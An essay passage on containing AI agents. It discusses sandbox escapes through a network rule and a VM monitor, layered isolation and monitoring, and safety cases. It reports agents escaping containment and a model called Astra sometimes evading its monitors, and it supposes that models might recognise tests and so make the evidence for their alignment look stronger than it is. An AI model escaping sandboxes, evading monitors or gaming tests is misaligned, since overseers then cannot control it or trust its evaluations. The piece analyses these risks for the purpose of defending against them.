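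OpenAI's missed warnings and unpatched kernel flaw support much of this view. However, a network rule with a higher score might not have stopped the agents, because even an irreversible kernel rule would have let the same traffic through if it allowed connections to Artifactory. Removing that connection would have stopped them, but they could not then have installed packages from Artifactory.

The stronger reply is Dinaburg's test, in which the agent escaped even the newest version of a common virtual machine monitor. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) endorses Dinaburg's conclusion, though the test does not show that a smaller monitor on a separate machine would fail. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens responds to the incidents by urging researchers to develop hardware and software that make escapes harder. His own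 group published work on this in 2025.

Even the TechRadar article treats good construction as insufficient. It criticises the scale for ignoring what happens after an escape and how quickly an alert reaches a person, and it recommends automatic shutdown.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, containment and alignment (training the model to behave as its developers and users intend) at every stage of training. For Astra, OpenAI tightened isolation, required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use and extended monitoring to all external use with tools. It calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer.

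A safety case would explain why such a combination is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. In the failing-test example, the claim might be that the agent will not leak the programmer's credentials. The evidence could include the model's resistance to planted comments, a test showing that the sandbox denies access to the file, and how quickly a monitor stops a suspicious run.

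The main advantage of a combined case is that it can cover the harmful mail and dangerous advice that containment leaves out. It also makes each assumption visible, so an outside reviewer can challenge it, but only if the developer discloses enough about the sandbox. Mickens notes that companies have reasons to keep such details secret, but that more outside scrutiny helps find problems.

The best objection to OpenAI's argument is that its layers may fail together. Training that makes a model better at controlling its reasoning could weaken the monitor, and a model that recognises tests could make the evidence for alignment look stronger than it is. An agent capable of getting past both would also be the most likely to find a flaw in the sandbox. Multiplying failure rates from ordinary runs would therefore underestimate the danger, so the safety case needs tests in which the model is already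 trying to escape and hide. OpenAI has tested Astra's monitors in this way, and Astra sometimes evaded them.
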